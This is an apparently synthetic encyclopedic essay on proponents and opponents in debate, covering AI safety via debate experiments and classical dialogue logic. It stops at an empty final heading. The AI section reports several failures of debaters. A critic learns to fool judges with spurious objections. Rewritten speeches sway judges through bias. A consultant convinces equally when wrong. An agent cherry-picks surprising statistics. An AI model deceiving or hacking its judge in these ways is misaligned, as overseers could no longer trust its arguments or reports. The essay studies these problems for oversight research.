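# Opposing roles in debate: whether a proponent and an opponent help a judge find the truth

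## The parties to a debate and what it means to surface the truth

In a formal debate, one party defends a claim and another challenges it, usually in front of a third who judges. Courts and election debates work this way. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied a version in which AI systems argue and a person, or a weaker AI system, judges. They hope the exchange will let the judge settle questions the judge could not have answered alone.

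The proponent asserts a claim and must defend it. The opponent challenges it, either by casting doubt on it or by defending a contrary claim. The judge, a third party who usually knows less than the debaters, decides after hearing the exchange. ICAR's *Roles*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, treats the judge as the model case of a third party, someone who for the time being accepts neither side and asks for more arguments. The entry also distinguishes the roles from the people who fill them, since one person thinking a matter over can take up all three in turn. Theories of dialogue give these roles formal rules.

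### A claim that one case can refute

Suppose an AI model writes a short program and claims that it returns the correct median of every list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. The program sorts the list and returns the entry just past the halfway point. Given 3, 9, 4, it correctly returns 4. The opponent responds with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, for which the program returns 3 but the median is 2.5. The judge can confirm that the claim is false without reading the code, by running the program once on this list and averaging 2 and 3 by hand.

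The claim covered every list, so one failure disproves it. The opponent did the harder work of searching for a list that breaks the program, and the judge only had to check it. The opponent didn't defend a rival program and may not have been able to write one. The judge now knows that this program is wrong but still doesn't have a correct one.

If the opponent reports no failure, the judge learns something only to the extent that the opponent could have found one and would have reported it. An idle or incompetent opponent would report nothing even if the program were wrong. Much of the argument about whether to reward an opponent for winning is about this problem.

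Real experiments have the same structure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming problems and visual puzzles, and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree without offering its own answer. On the programming problems, a useful critic could give the judge an input that made the code fail. The critic helped in three of the five debater-judge pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge was much less likely to check anything once a critic had spoken. So a counterexample helps if the judge runs it; otherwise the judge is still weighing one party's word against another's.

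The claim that secure property rights caused a country's economic growth over thirty years is of a different sort. The opponent can name a second country that grew without them, and the proponent can reply that the second country had oil. Each answer opens a further dispute about the data, the choice of comparison, or what would have happened otherwise. The judge never gets a case to run, and the opponent may be entirely right yet have no short demonstration to offer.

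Many claims fall between the median and the growth of nations. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine that everyone accepts a claim in social science if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proponent counts 66 in favour. If there is in fact no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of the 66 are false entries. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false entry, and one who checks ten different papers will miss them all only about 4 percent of the time. If the proponent had counted 50 in favour, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The question and the rule for settling it are the same in both cases, but the opponent's work is several times greater in the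 second. How much an opponent can help a judge therefore depends on how many of the proponent's entries must be false for the claim to fail, as well as on the opponent's skill.

### The oversight problem

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding the outputs that people, or other models, rate highly. This works as long as the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that as systems become more capable, people may be unable to judge efficiently whether a system's behaviour is desirable or whether its justification is valid. Researchers call the task of giving accurate feedback despite this difficulty "scalable oversight". Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives the example of asking a model which molecules might treat a new disease, where the answer is useless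 without some reason to trust it. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. If nobody thinks to forbid it, the agent may compute hundreds of statistics on subgroups and build the paper around the most surprising one, and a reader of the finished paper may have no way to tell. The oversight problem arises when the judge could not have done the work, unlike in the median example, where the judge could probably have written the program with a little effort.

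*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game in which two of them each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human picks a winner. The paper based the proposal on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and supported it with a theorem about idealised debaters. After training, users can take the first answer and skip the debate.

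To measure what the opponent adds, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer before the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy and had the expert argue for the wrong answer half the time. This was meant to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where raters cannot tell true from false and training teaches a model to sound truthful. With people as debaters and judges, the judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy.

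Consultancy is a rather weak baseline, though. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, observe that beating it shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. One remedy is open consultancy, where the expert chooses which answer to defend. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make a lone expert any safer to rely on. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried it with AI models as both consultant and judge, the consultant convinced the judge equally well whether the answer it had chosen was right or wrong.

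### Three meanings of surfacing the truth

People who say that debate surfaces the truth may mean any of three things:

1. *Judge accuracy*: the judge decides correctly more often after hearing the debate.
2. *Honest advantage*: arguing honestly for the truth is the strategy most likely to win, so a debater who only wants to win has reason to be honest.
3. *Better answers after training*: a model whose training rewarded it for winning debates ends up giving more correct answers.

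The hope behind the 2018 proposal is that honesty wins, so training models to win makes them honest, and that the judge's verdicts stay reliable throughout. But any one of these can hold while another fails, and much of the disagreement about debate comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have a neat example of judge accuracy with no honest advantage at all. In a protocol they name OpenTrust, a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems the model they tested chose the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, so the judge would have been right more than 90 percent of the time too, with no oversight whatever. They propose to measure the incentive directly. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p_F the probability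 that the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. The agent score difference is then

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29, and the model does better by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they belong to different conversations. They do add up to 1 when two identical debaters argue opposite sides simultaneously, since the judge then reads the same transcript either way. In that format, accuracy and honest advantage are equivalent. The measure covers only how debaters argue now, so it cannot detect a dishonest strategy that no model has found yet.

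Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for such strategies in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They built AI debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The size of the effect deserves some caution, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. The result undermines the hope that *plain* honest argument is the best strategy, but it doesn't show that lying wins. An honest debater can use jargon too, and if both sides do so, the advantage may cancel out. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020)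 raises a related worry that some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to truth, for instance because the argument for them has more parts.

An advantage for the honest debater does not guarantee an accurate judge either. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, 46 percent of the wrong verdicts happened because the honest debater overlooked an argument or piece of evidence that could have won the debate.

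The gap is even wider in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's standard in advance and must infer it from verdicts, one per question, without ever seeing the true answer. It constructs problems in which a winning strategy for the correct answer exists, but two debaters playing against each other cannot learn it, while two cooperating debaters learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. The proofs show that such problems exist but do not establish how common they are. The paper also shows that a mostly accurate judge may not be enough, because a learner can master some problems after d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts on those problems force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k.

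Training also changes which arguments the judge hears. A judge who copes well with untrained debaters may do badly against arguments that training has selected for their effect on that judge. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking, and it can coexist with progress. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model that gave the answers became more accurate while its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. That debate would have looked successful from the answers alone, but perhaps not from the verdicts alone, so Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked both in their own training runs.

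### Two ways to be ahead of the judge

Results also depend on why the judge needs help. The debaters may see material that the judge cannot, which is an information gap, or they may reason better about the same material, which is a capability gap. A judge who can see the median program but misses the flaw faces a capability gap. If finding the flaw requires a specification that the judge hasn't been given, the judge faces an information gap.

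Michael and colleagues created an information gap with science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, which could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story in each round. Quotations give the judge evidence to rely on, but they also make it hard to tell what the arguments contribute. As Bowman pointed out, a long enough debate on this task ends up quoting the entire story, so the judge can ignore the debaters and read it. Elasky and colleagues studied a capability gap. In one of their pairings, the debater could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles on its own and the judge 12.5 percent, although both could see every puzzle in full.

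Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat leaving the judge to answer alone when the judge could not see the source article. When nothing was hidden, the advantage was small or absent. This suggests some of debate's early success came from giving the judge evidence, which is valuable but is not the ability that overseers of a much stronger reasoner would most need.

Human judges may do better than that. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no privileged text and instead had a strong model argue before non-expert judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, which is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. The experiment also shows that the two gaps are hard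 to separate in practice, since its topics were little-known scientific developments and the model presumably knew facts about them that the judges did not.

### Whether opposition helps, and whether it must be adversarial

All these set-ups combine a party that raises objections, an assignment from the experimenters to raise them and, often, a reward for winning. Bowman said the adversarial piece of the human experiments was not "really crisply theoretically necessary", though it had proved very helpful. A member of his audience replied that science manages with peer review, in which the reviewer plays devil's advocate a little without arguing for anything he disbelieves. Bowman answered that such arrangements work because we trust people to believe what they offer to defend. He thought we should not assume that of AI systems, which puts us closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives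 are suspect.

Not all the later evidence favours adversarial debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format did 6.3 percent better on average with the weakest judge and slightly worse with the two stronger ones, but only one pair of consultants was tested. This is weak evidence for either format, but the comparison separates two questions that the word "debate" tends to merge: whether a judge gets closer to the truth when someone has the job of opposing the claim, and if so, whether that opponent must be trying to win.

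## How theories of dialogue define the proponent and the opponent

An opponent may ask for reasons, give a counterexample or argue for a different claim, and both parties' duties depend on which of these the opponent does. Philosophers have written rules for such exchanges since the fourth century BC. The rules differ most on how much the opponent has to prove and whether a party may take back what it has said.

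### Aristotle's questioner and the medieval respondent

In *Topics*, Aristotle describes a debate in which an answerer lays down a thesis and a questioner tries to derive its opposite from the answers to a series of questions. The answerer is therefore the proponent and the questioner is the opponent, although the opponent builds the argument. The questioner's job is to make the answerer state the most extreme paradoxes that follow from the thesis, while the answerer's is to make the thesis appear to be at fault rather than its defender.

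The questioner can use only what the answerer has granted, so an answerer who granted nothing could block any argument. Aristotle says nobody had yet set out what an answerer should grant when the parties are inquiring together instead of competing, so he proposes rules based on the idea that a good argument starts from premises that people accept more readily than its conclusion. Suppose the thesis is that nothing moves. Most people reject it, so the questioner is arguing for what nearly everyone believes, and the answerer should grant only premises that are even more widely accepted. If the thesis is popular, the questioner is arguing for something unpopular, and the answerer should grant more. The answerer doesn't have to believe the thesis, and someone defending an opinion of Heraclitus should answer as Heraclitus would have.

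Aristotle tells questioners to hide which answer they need and to ask for the most important admission last. They should sometimes object to their own argument to look impartial, and they can pad it with unnecessary material, because the extra detail obscures where the fallacy lies. Yet he also writes that the two parties have a common aim, and that a "bad partner" is anyone, on either side, who gets in its way. Scholars disagree about how to reconcile these passages. *Vencedores e derrotados no debate dialético de acordo com Aristóteles* (2024) disputes a reading on which these debates had no winners or losers, because that reading makes the deceptive tactics hard to explain.

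Medieval logicians turned the exchange into a stricter exercise, the *obligatio*. The opponent posits a proposition, usually a false one, and the respondent agrees to uphold it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*). The opponent then puts forward other propositions one at a time, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each. Under Walter Burley's rules, the respondent concedes whatever follows from the posited proposition together with the answers so far, denies whatever conflicts with them, and answers everything else according to the known facts. Dutilh Novaes (2005), in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, treats this as a game that the respondent loses by conceding a contradiction and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent until time runs out.

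A respondent can play this game perfectly and still end up conceding nonsense. Suppose the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, and then proposes that either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania or the moon is made of cheese. The posited proposition doesn't settle this, so the respondent goes by the facts and concedes it, because Atlanta is not the capital. The opponent then proposes that the moon is made of cheese. The respondent has to concede this too, because it follows from what they have already accepted. The rules ensure only that the respondent's answers are consistent, which is not a flaw, since the exercise was never meant to discover facts.

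### The dialogue games of Lorenzen and Lorenz

Around 1960 the German logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz used a game between a proponent and an opponent to explain logic itself. In their account, to know what "and" or "if" means is to know how to challenge and defend a statement that contains it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the rules:

- When a player asserts "A and B", the other may ask for either half, and the first must then assert it.
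- When a player asserts "A or B", the other may ask for a half, but the first chooses which one to assert.
- When a player asserts "A implies B", the other challenges it by asserting A, and the first answers by asserting B.
- When a player asserts "not A", the other challenges it by asserting A, and there is no direct answer.

The proponent opens by asserting a thesis. After that the players take turns, and every move must challenge or answer an earlier one. Before they start, each fixes how many times it may challenge the same statement, which keeps the game finite. A player who has no move left loses.

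A further rule applies only to the proponent, which may assert an atomic statement (one with no "and", "or", "implies" or "not" in it) only if the opponent has already asserted it. The proponent therefore can't win by bringing in facts of its own.

In the example of the faulty median program, let p be the statement that the program handles lists of even length correctly, and let q be the statement that it returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. If p is true, then q must be true.

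The first thesis is ((p and (p implies q)) implies q). The opponent may challenge each statement once and the proponent twice.

1. The proponent asserts the thesis.
2. The opponent challenges it by asserting the first part, (p and (p implies q)). The proponent now owes q, but may not assert it, because the opponent has not.
3. The proponent instead challenges what the opponent has just said, and asks for the left half.
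4. The opponent has to assert p.
5. The proponent uses its second challenge to ask for the right half.
6. The opponent has to assert (p implies q).
7. The proponent challenges this by asserting p, which it may do because the opponent asserted p at move 4.
8. The opponent's only possible answer is q.
9. The proponent asserts q, which answers the challenge from move 2. The opponent has nothing left to challenge, and the proponent wins.

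The opponent had no choice after the game began. It could have allowed itself more challenges at the start, but the proponent would have answered a repeated challenge in the same way. So the proponent has a winning strategy, which is a plan that wins against every sequence of replies.

The second thesis, (((p implies q) and q) implies p), looks rather similar.

1. The proponent asserts the thesis.
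2. The opponent challenges it by asserting ((p implies q) and q). The proponent owes p and may not assert it.
3. The proponent asks for the left half.
4. The opponent asserts (p implies q).
5. The proponent asks for the right half.
6. The opponent asserts q.

Now the proponent is stuck. To answer the challenge from move 2 or to challenge (p implies q), it would have to assert p, which the opponent has never asserted and can't be forced to assert. Asking for the halves in the other order makes no difference, so this time the opponent has the winning strategy. The reasoning is a familiar mistake. A program that printed 2.5 for every list would make q true but would still be useless on most lists of even length.

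### What a win shows

In these games a thesis is valid if and only if the proponent has a winning strategy for it. Validity concerns what follows from the premises and doesn't depend on whether they are true. The median program gets the list 1, 2, 3, 4 wrong, so p and q are both false. The proponent still wins the first game, because it only has to show that an opponent who grants the premises must also grant q. This win doesn't show what the program returns, so finding that out still requires running it.

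Critics have complained for decades that such dialogues have no content, since nobody can ask for a reason to believe an atomic statement. Later versions of the game fix this by letting the opponent ask for evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who says that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal can support the claim with a passport. Whether the passport is genuine depends on facts about the world, not on the logical rules.

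A single play shows even less than a strategy does, because either player may have chosen badly. The thesis (p and (p implies p)) is not valid, since the proponent cannot defend its left half. But if the opponent carelessly asks for the right half, the proponent wins. The thesis ((p and q) or (p implies p)) is valid, yet a proponent who chooses to defend the left half loses. The proponent would also have lost the first of the two games above if it had limited itself to one challenge per statement, because it needed both halves of the opponent's concession.

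### Commitments and how to withdraw them

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin designed dialogue games in which players can take back an assertion, which Lorenzen's games don't allow. In *Fallacies* (1970) he proposed to study dialectical systems, each of which is "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010). Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, argues that the fallacies mainly illustrated how considering intractable questions about logic in a dialogue changes them. Begging the question is an example. The argument "p, therefore p" is valid, so a theory of validity can't explain what is wrong with it. The fault appears only when a second person doubts p and has been given no reason for it except p.

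Hamblin's main device is the commitment store, a public list of the statements a participant is currently committed to, whether or not they believe them. In his best-known system, a speaker who states P adds it to their own store. P also enters the listener's store unless the listener objects at once, so silence counts as a concession. The listener can ask "Why P?", and the speaker must then give reasons, deny P, or declare "No commitment P", which removes P from the speaker's store.

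Suppose the proponent claims that the median program is correct and, when asked why, gives two reasons: the program sorts the list, and the entry just past the halfway point of a sorted list is always the median. The opponent accepts the first reason but gives the list 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample to the second. The proponent can then withdraw the second reason and look for a better one without giving up the first or starting again, as people usually do when they are trying to get something right.

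But if players can withdraw concessions freely, nobody need ever lose, because the proponent can escape a refutation at the last moment by withdrawing a concession it depends on. Making every concession binding would let a slip of the tongue decide the matter. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), offered two games. In the permissive game, players may withdraw concessions, but the other party can demand that they deal with any remaining commitment that still implies the withdrawn one. In the rigorous game, which is close to Lorenzen's, concessions are binding. The parties can play the permissive game for most of the discussion and switch to the rigorous one to settle a narrow point.

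Even in Lorenzen's games, whether (p or not p) is a logical truth depends on whether the proponent may answer a challenge twice. The opponent first challenges the proponent to assert either p or (not p). The proponent may not assert p until the opponent has, so it asserts (not p), and the opponent challenges this by asserting p. If players may answer only the latest open challenge, the proponent has no move and loses. If they may go back to an earlier challenge, the proponent can now answer the first one with p and wins. The stricter rule yields intuitionistic logic, in which proving "A or B" requires proving one of the two, and the looser rule yields classical logic.

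### Kinds of dialogue and stages of discussion

Only some conversations have a proponent and an opponent in this sense. Walton and Krabbe distinguish six basic types of dialogue by the situation each starts from and by its purpose.

| Type | Starting situation | Goal of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | To resolve the conflict by argument |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | To establish it together |
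| Negotiation | The parties' interests conflict | To make a deal |
| Deliberation | Someone has to act | To reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | One party knows something that another does not | To pass it on |
| Eristic | The parties are hostile | To settle into some kind of accommodation |

The roles of proponent and opponent belong most naturally to persuasion. In an inquiry, a participant may raise a serious objection without having a side, because nobody has yet asserted anything. In a negotiation, "Why should I accept that?" is usually a request for a better offer, not for evidence. Formal debate doesn't fit neatly into one type of dialogue, because debaters try to resolve a conflict of views by argument but also try to beat each other in front of an audience, as people do in a quarrel. A move that is reasonable in one type of dialogue can be an abuse in another, so participants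 who disagree about which type they are in will probably accuse each other of cheating.

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst described an ideal form of persuasion, which they called a critical discussion. The proponent, whom they call the protagonist, defends a standpoint, and the opponent, or antagonist, criticises it. The discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, it becomes clear that one party doesn't accept the other's standpoint. In the opening stage, the parties settle who will defend what, which facts they both accept, and how they will test the arguments. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist presents arguments and the antagonist questions them. In the concluding stage, the parties decide whether the defence has succeeded. The antagonist must retract the doubt if it has, and the protagonist must retract the standpoint if it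 hasn't.

Whether a dispute can be resolved depends mostly on what the parties agree to in the opening stage. Two people who disagree about the median program can agree in advance to settle what it returns for a particular list by running it on that list. The parties to the dispute over property rights and growth may have no such shared test, so they can argue for years without reaching the concluding stage.

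### Doubting a claim and denying it

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call a dispute *non-mixed* if the antagonist only questions the other party's standpoint, and *mixed* if the antagonist also defends the opposite standpoint. This difference determines who has the burden of proof, which is the duty to give reasons for a claim when asked or else withdraw it. Only the proponent has this duty in a non-mixed dispute, while each party in a mixed dispute has it for its own claim.

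An opponent who asks how the median program handles lists of even length is only expressing doubt. If the proponent can't answer, it should withdraw the claim that the program is correct, but the opponent hasn't shown that the program is wrong. An opponent who says that the program *is* wrong must give a reason, such as the program's failure on the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Expressing doubt is easier than refuting a claim, but it establishes less. A judge who treats an undefended claim as refuted wrongly credits the doubter with showing that the claim is false.

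Defending a rival answer is more demanding still. If one party says that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 3 and the other says that it is 2, each can refute the other, because both are wrong. Both should withdraw their claims, and the question stays open. Refuting one answer establishes the other only if one of the two has to be right. Experimenters guarantee this when they assign AI debaters two answers, exactly one of which is correct, but outside experiments it often isn't guaranteed.

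Theories disagree about which role should express doubt. ICAR assigns doubt to the third party and reserves the opponent's role for someone who speaks against the proposal, so a person who only asks questions would not be an opponent. The opponent in a logic game does something between doubting a proposal and speaking against it. According to *Logical validity, bounded rationality, and pragma-dialectics* (2014), this opponent is committed only to the claim that the conclusion may be false in at least one case where all the premises are true. In the second game above, the opponent has to maintain only that the premises allow the program to fail on lists of even length, not that it does fail on them.

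Without some limit on doubt, an opponent could ask "Why?" after every answer and never stop, so most theories set one. The oldest, Aristotle's, is in some ways the best. It applies when the questioner has cited many particular cases and asks the answerer to accept the general rule they support. An answerer who refuses must give a counterexample, or at least some argument against the rule, and Aristotle considers it ill-tempered to do neither. He is wary of the second option because Zeno's arguments against motion were hard to answer, yet gave nobody a reason to stop asserting that things move. The burden starts with the questioner, who has to bring the cases, and shifts to the answerer once there are enough of them, because continued refusal is then a position that needs support.

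### Prover and Skeptic

Catarina Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher of logic, uses the two roles to explain why mathematical proofs look the way they do. *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (Dutilh Novaes, 2015) reconstructs a proof as a dialogue between Prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic, who wants to prevent this, though not by every possible means. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then asserts further statements that are supposed to follow. Skeptic's three moves are to grant a premise, to offer a counterexample to a step, and to ask for clarification when a step is not convincing enough. Skeptic grants premises provisionally, for the sake of argument, and doesn't have to believe them.

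Prover loses if Skeptic finds a counterexample. If every step preserves truth in all possible cases, Skeptic can never find one, and the proof is a winning strategy for Prover.

Skeptic's requests for clarification have a different purpose, which is to make Prover's steps small enough to be convincing. Without them, Prover could ask Skeptic to grant the axioms of number theory and then go straight to Fermat's Last Theorem. We know that this step has no counterexamples, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, but it is worthless as a proof because it gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. A Prover who only wanted to avoid counterexamples would do well to take enormous steps. Skeptic's right to ask for smaller ones makes the exchange partly cooperative, which is why Dutilh Novaes calls it semi-adversarial. In her later book, *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), she finds valuable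 insights in Lorenzen's dialogues but concludes that they fail as a philosophical account of deduction.

Dutilh Novaes accepts that published proofs are monologues, but holds that the method has absorbed Skeptic's role. A mathematician working alone checks each step for the gaps and counterexamples that a Skeptic would have raised. Aristotle similarly advised answerers to try attacking a thesis themselves before defending it against anyone else.

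Skeptic's job is harder in some versions of the game than in others. In *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, French imagines two logic students, Penelope and Scott. Penelope claims that (p implies r) follows from (p implies q) and (q implies r). Scott grants her both premises, along with p, and asks how she will get r. She says she can get it from q. He asks why he should grant q, and she says it follows from p. He asks why he should grant p, and she points out that he already has. Scott may not question what is obviously correct, so he has nothing left to ask.

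The form of Penelope's statements determines everything Scott says, except which of several open claims he questions first. French writes that the Skeptic's moves require no creativity, and that Prover could play both parts with a randomising device. This account shows how one person could absorb the role, but it leaves out counterexamples, which are the difficult part of opposing most claims outside formal logic. Someone had to think of trying the median program on a list with four entries, for example, whereas a machine could ask Scott's questions.

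### What the rules assume about the players

Lorenzen's rules guarantee that a proponent can always win with a valid thesis and an opponent can always defeat an invalid one, provided they find the right moves. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dialogical logic suggests that we should often think of the players as idealised agents, each described by a function that fixes its moves, and not as people in an actual contest. Each play ends after finitely many moves with a definite winner. But first-order logic, the logic of statements with "every" and "some", is undecidable, so no mechanical procedure can determine, for every thesis, whether the proponent has a winning strategy.

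Under the rule for "every", when the proponent claims that something holds in every case, the opponent chooses a case and the proponent has to defend the claim for that one. Choosing a useful case is left to the opponent's ability. For example, an opponent who challenges the median program with the list 3, 9, 4 has followed the rules but achieved nothing, because the program gets that list right.

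Several of the theories also rely on good faith. A critical discussion ends properly only if the loser admits losing, and Hamblin's stores are useful only if players don't withdraw statements merely to escape defeat. Aristotle writes that when an answerer refuses to cooperate, lying in wait for the questioner and becoming abusive, the questioner sometimes has to attack the answerer rather than the position.

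Aristotle's debates may have had an audience to judge them, but the later theories give a third party little or nothing to do. ICAR describes dialectical exchange as what remains when the third party leaves and rules replace its judgment. In a Lorenzen game, the rules determine the winner, and anyone can check the result. In a critical discussion, the parties decide the outcome themselves, using tests they have agreed on. French likewise requires Prover and Skeptic to agree on what counts as an adequate response to a challenge. A judge who understands less than either of them can see that Skeptic has stopped asking questions, but can't tell whether the last answer was good enough or Skeptic missed a flaw in it.

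## Whether an opponent has to be an adversary

The rules of a dialogue game specify which moves an opponent may make, but not the opponent's motive for making them. A colleague who hopes a proof is sound may find the same gap in it as a rival who hopes it isn't. Argumentation theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether someone can play the opponent's role without being an adversary. The dispute has been hard to settle partly because they mean different things by "adversarial".

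### Moulton's criticism of the adversary method

Much of the dispute goes back to *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, a 1983 paper by the philosopher Janice Moulton. She argued that philosophers had come to treat one way of arguing as standard, in which someone defends a thesis and everyone else looks for a counterexample. Counterexamples are easy to produce and score, so a field that rewards them neglects the slower work of developing a theory. The method also goes with a combative manner that people associate with men, which helps keep women out.

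The complaint about counterexamples is fair for claims like the one about property rights and growth, which need comparison and repair more than refutation. It is less fair for claims that a single case can refute, like the one about the median program. The complaint about women is harder to assess. In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, Govier (2021), one of the main participants in the dispute, recalls that philosophers became less harsh at conferences and that more women entered the field, but she doesn't claim that one change caused the other.

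Even if Moulton is right on both counts, it follows only that philosophers shouldn't rely on this method alone. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil’s Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, find three things in the method she criticizes: the wish to win, the division into opposing roles, and a preference for deductive reasoning. If the wish to win causes the harm, philosophers could keep the roles and try to change the motive, but that won't help if the roles themselves are the cause.

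### Govier's argument that every arguer has opponents

In her 1999 book *The Philosophy of Argument*, Govier responded to this criticism by distinguishing two kinds of adversariality. *Minimal adversariality* is logical, in that someone who accepts a claim is committed to rejecting whatever is incompatible with it. *Ancillary adversariality* is the unpleasantness that often accompanies this, such as hostility, name-calling, dogmatism and failure to listen. Her conference paper *Argument, Adversariality, And Controversy* (1998) quotes an example of the second kind. In six sentences on ethnic identity in the United States, a Harvard professor accuses another scholar of misconstruing a central distinction, being ill-informed about history and propagating an absurd idea. He gives no argument for any of these charges, and he could have disagreed just as completely without the insults.

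Govier thought that arguers could do without ancillary adversariality but perhaps not without the minimal kind, because arguing for a claim seemed to bring opponents with it. Her argument has six steps:

1. I hold X.
2. So I think that X is correct.
3. So I think that not-X is incorrect.
4. So I think that people who hold not-X are mistaken.
5. If I argue for X, I am therefore arguing against not-X.
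6. People who hold not-X are therefore my opponents as far as X is concerned.

She put question marks beside steps 5 and 6 herself, but her critics also objected to earlier steps. Catherine Hundleby pointed out that people can argue without holding X. They may pool reasons to solve a problem, or try out a claim they are unsure of. *Adversariality and Argumentation* (Casey, 2020) sets out her objections to the next steps. People hold all sorts of beliefs without noticing, so "I hold X" doesn't imply that I have considered whether X is correct. And no one has considered everything that is incompatible with what they believe.

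Casey thinks these steps work better for commitments, the public undertakings that Hamblin recorded in "commitment stores", than for beliefs. Someone publicly committed to the claim that the earth is round is also committed to its having a circumference, even if they have never thought about it. But the argument, restated in terms of commitments, is about relations between statements. Phyllis Rooney observes that logic already has words for these relations, such as "contradictory" and "inconsistent", so the word "opponent" isn't needed.

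Step 5 is more defensible than Govier's question mark suggests. Evidence that raises the probability of X lowers the probability of not-X by the same amount, so anyone who gives good evidence for X also gives evidence against not-X. Step 6 moves from claims to people, and no earlier step justifies that move. Two doctors may favour incompatible diagnoses while both want the patient to get the right treatment. Each has evidence against the other's diagnosis, and each would be glad to hear the other's evidence. Rooney holds that people who argue share the aim of finding the truth, and so are better described as partners. Many arguers do not share that aim, but a single pair who do is enough to show that step 6 does not follow.

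In 2021 Govier conceded that the model was flawed, that she could have questioned the inferences from step 2 onwards, and that someone exploring how a claim might be justified needn't hold it. She still thinks all argument has an adversarial element, because to argue is to try to support a conclusion, and nobody can do that properly while ignoring objections that would undermine it. Even someone writing a letter to a newspaper ought to think about what readers might say, although most of them can't reply and the dialogue is imaginary.

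This argument is much better than the original, but it supports a different conclusion, that the proponent has a duty to deal with objections. It doesn't require a second person to raise them. Govier had already described, in her 1998 paper, a person deciding whether to travel to Africa who thinks of reasons to go and then of replies to those reasons. She wrote that we might call the critical voice an inner opponent, but one that helps. She also thought that a critic whose objections improve an account is more like an aide.

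### Why politeness doesn't solve the problem

Govier recommended politeness, which should remove hostility from an argument if hostility can be separated from disagreement. Hundleby replied that the rules of politeness differ for men and women. People may hear a woman's assertions as suggestions or questions if she follows the rules by not sounding too assertive, and may dismiss her as rude or irrational if she breaks them. So one person's reasons may count for less even when everyone is polite. Govier accepted the criticism, though she doubted that anyone should advise women to be rude instead. She also accepted Audrey Yap and Tempest Henning's point that respect doesn't take the same form everywhere. She had treated openness and directness as signs of respect, but people in some cultures value indirectness.

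The objection also shows that the distinction between minimal and ancillary adversariality misses an important kind of harm. The distinction mostly separates good manners from bad, but harm can also come from what an arguer is trying to achieve. As Stevens and Cohen point out, someone who is out to win can be perfectly courteous. Insisting on civility can itself be a tactic, since it may force the other person to choose between seeming mean and losing authority.

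### Opposition without opponents

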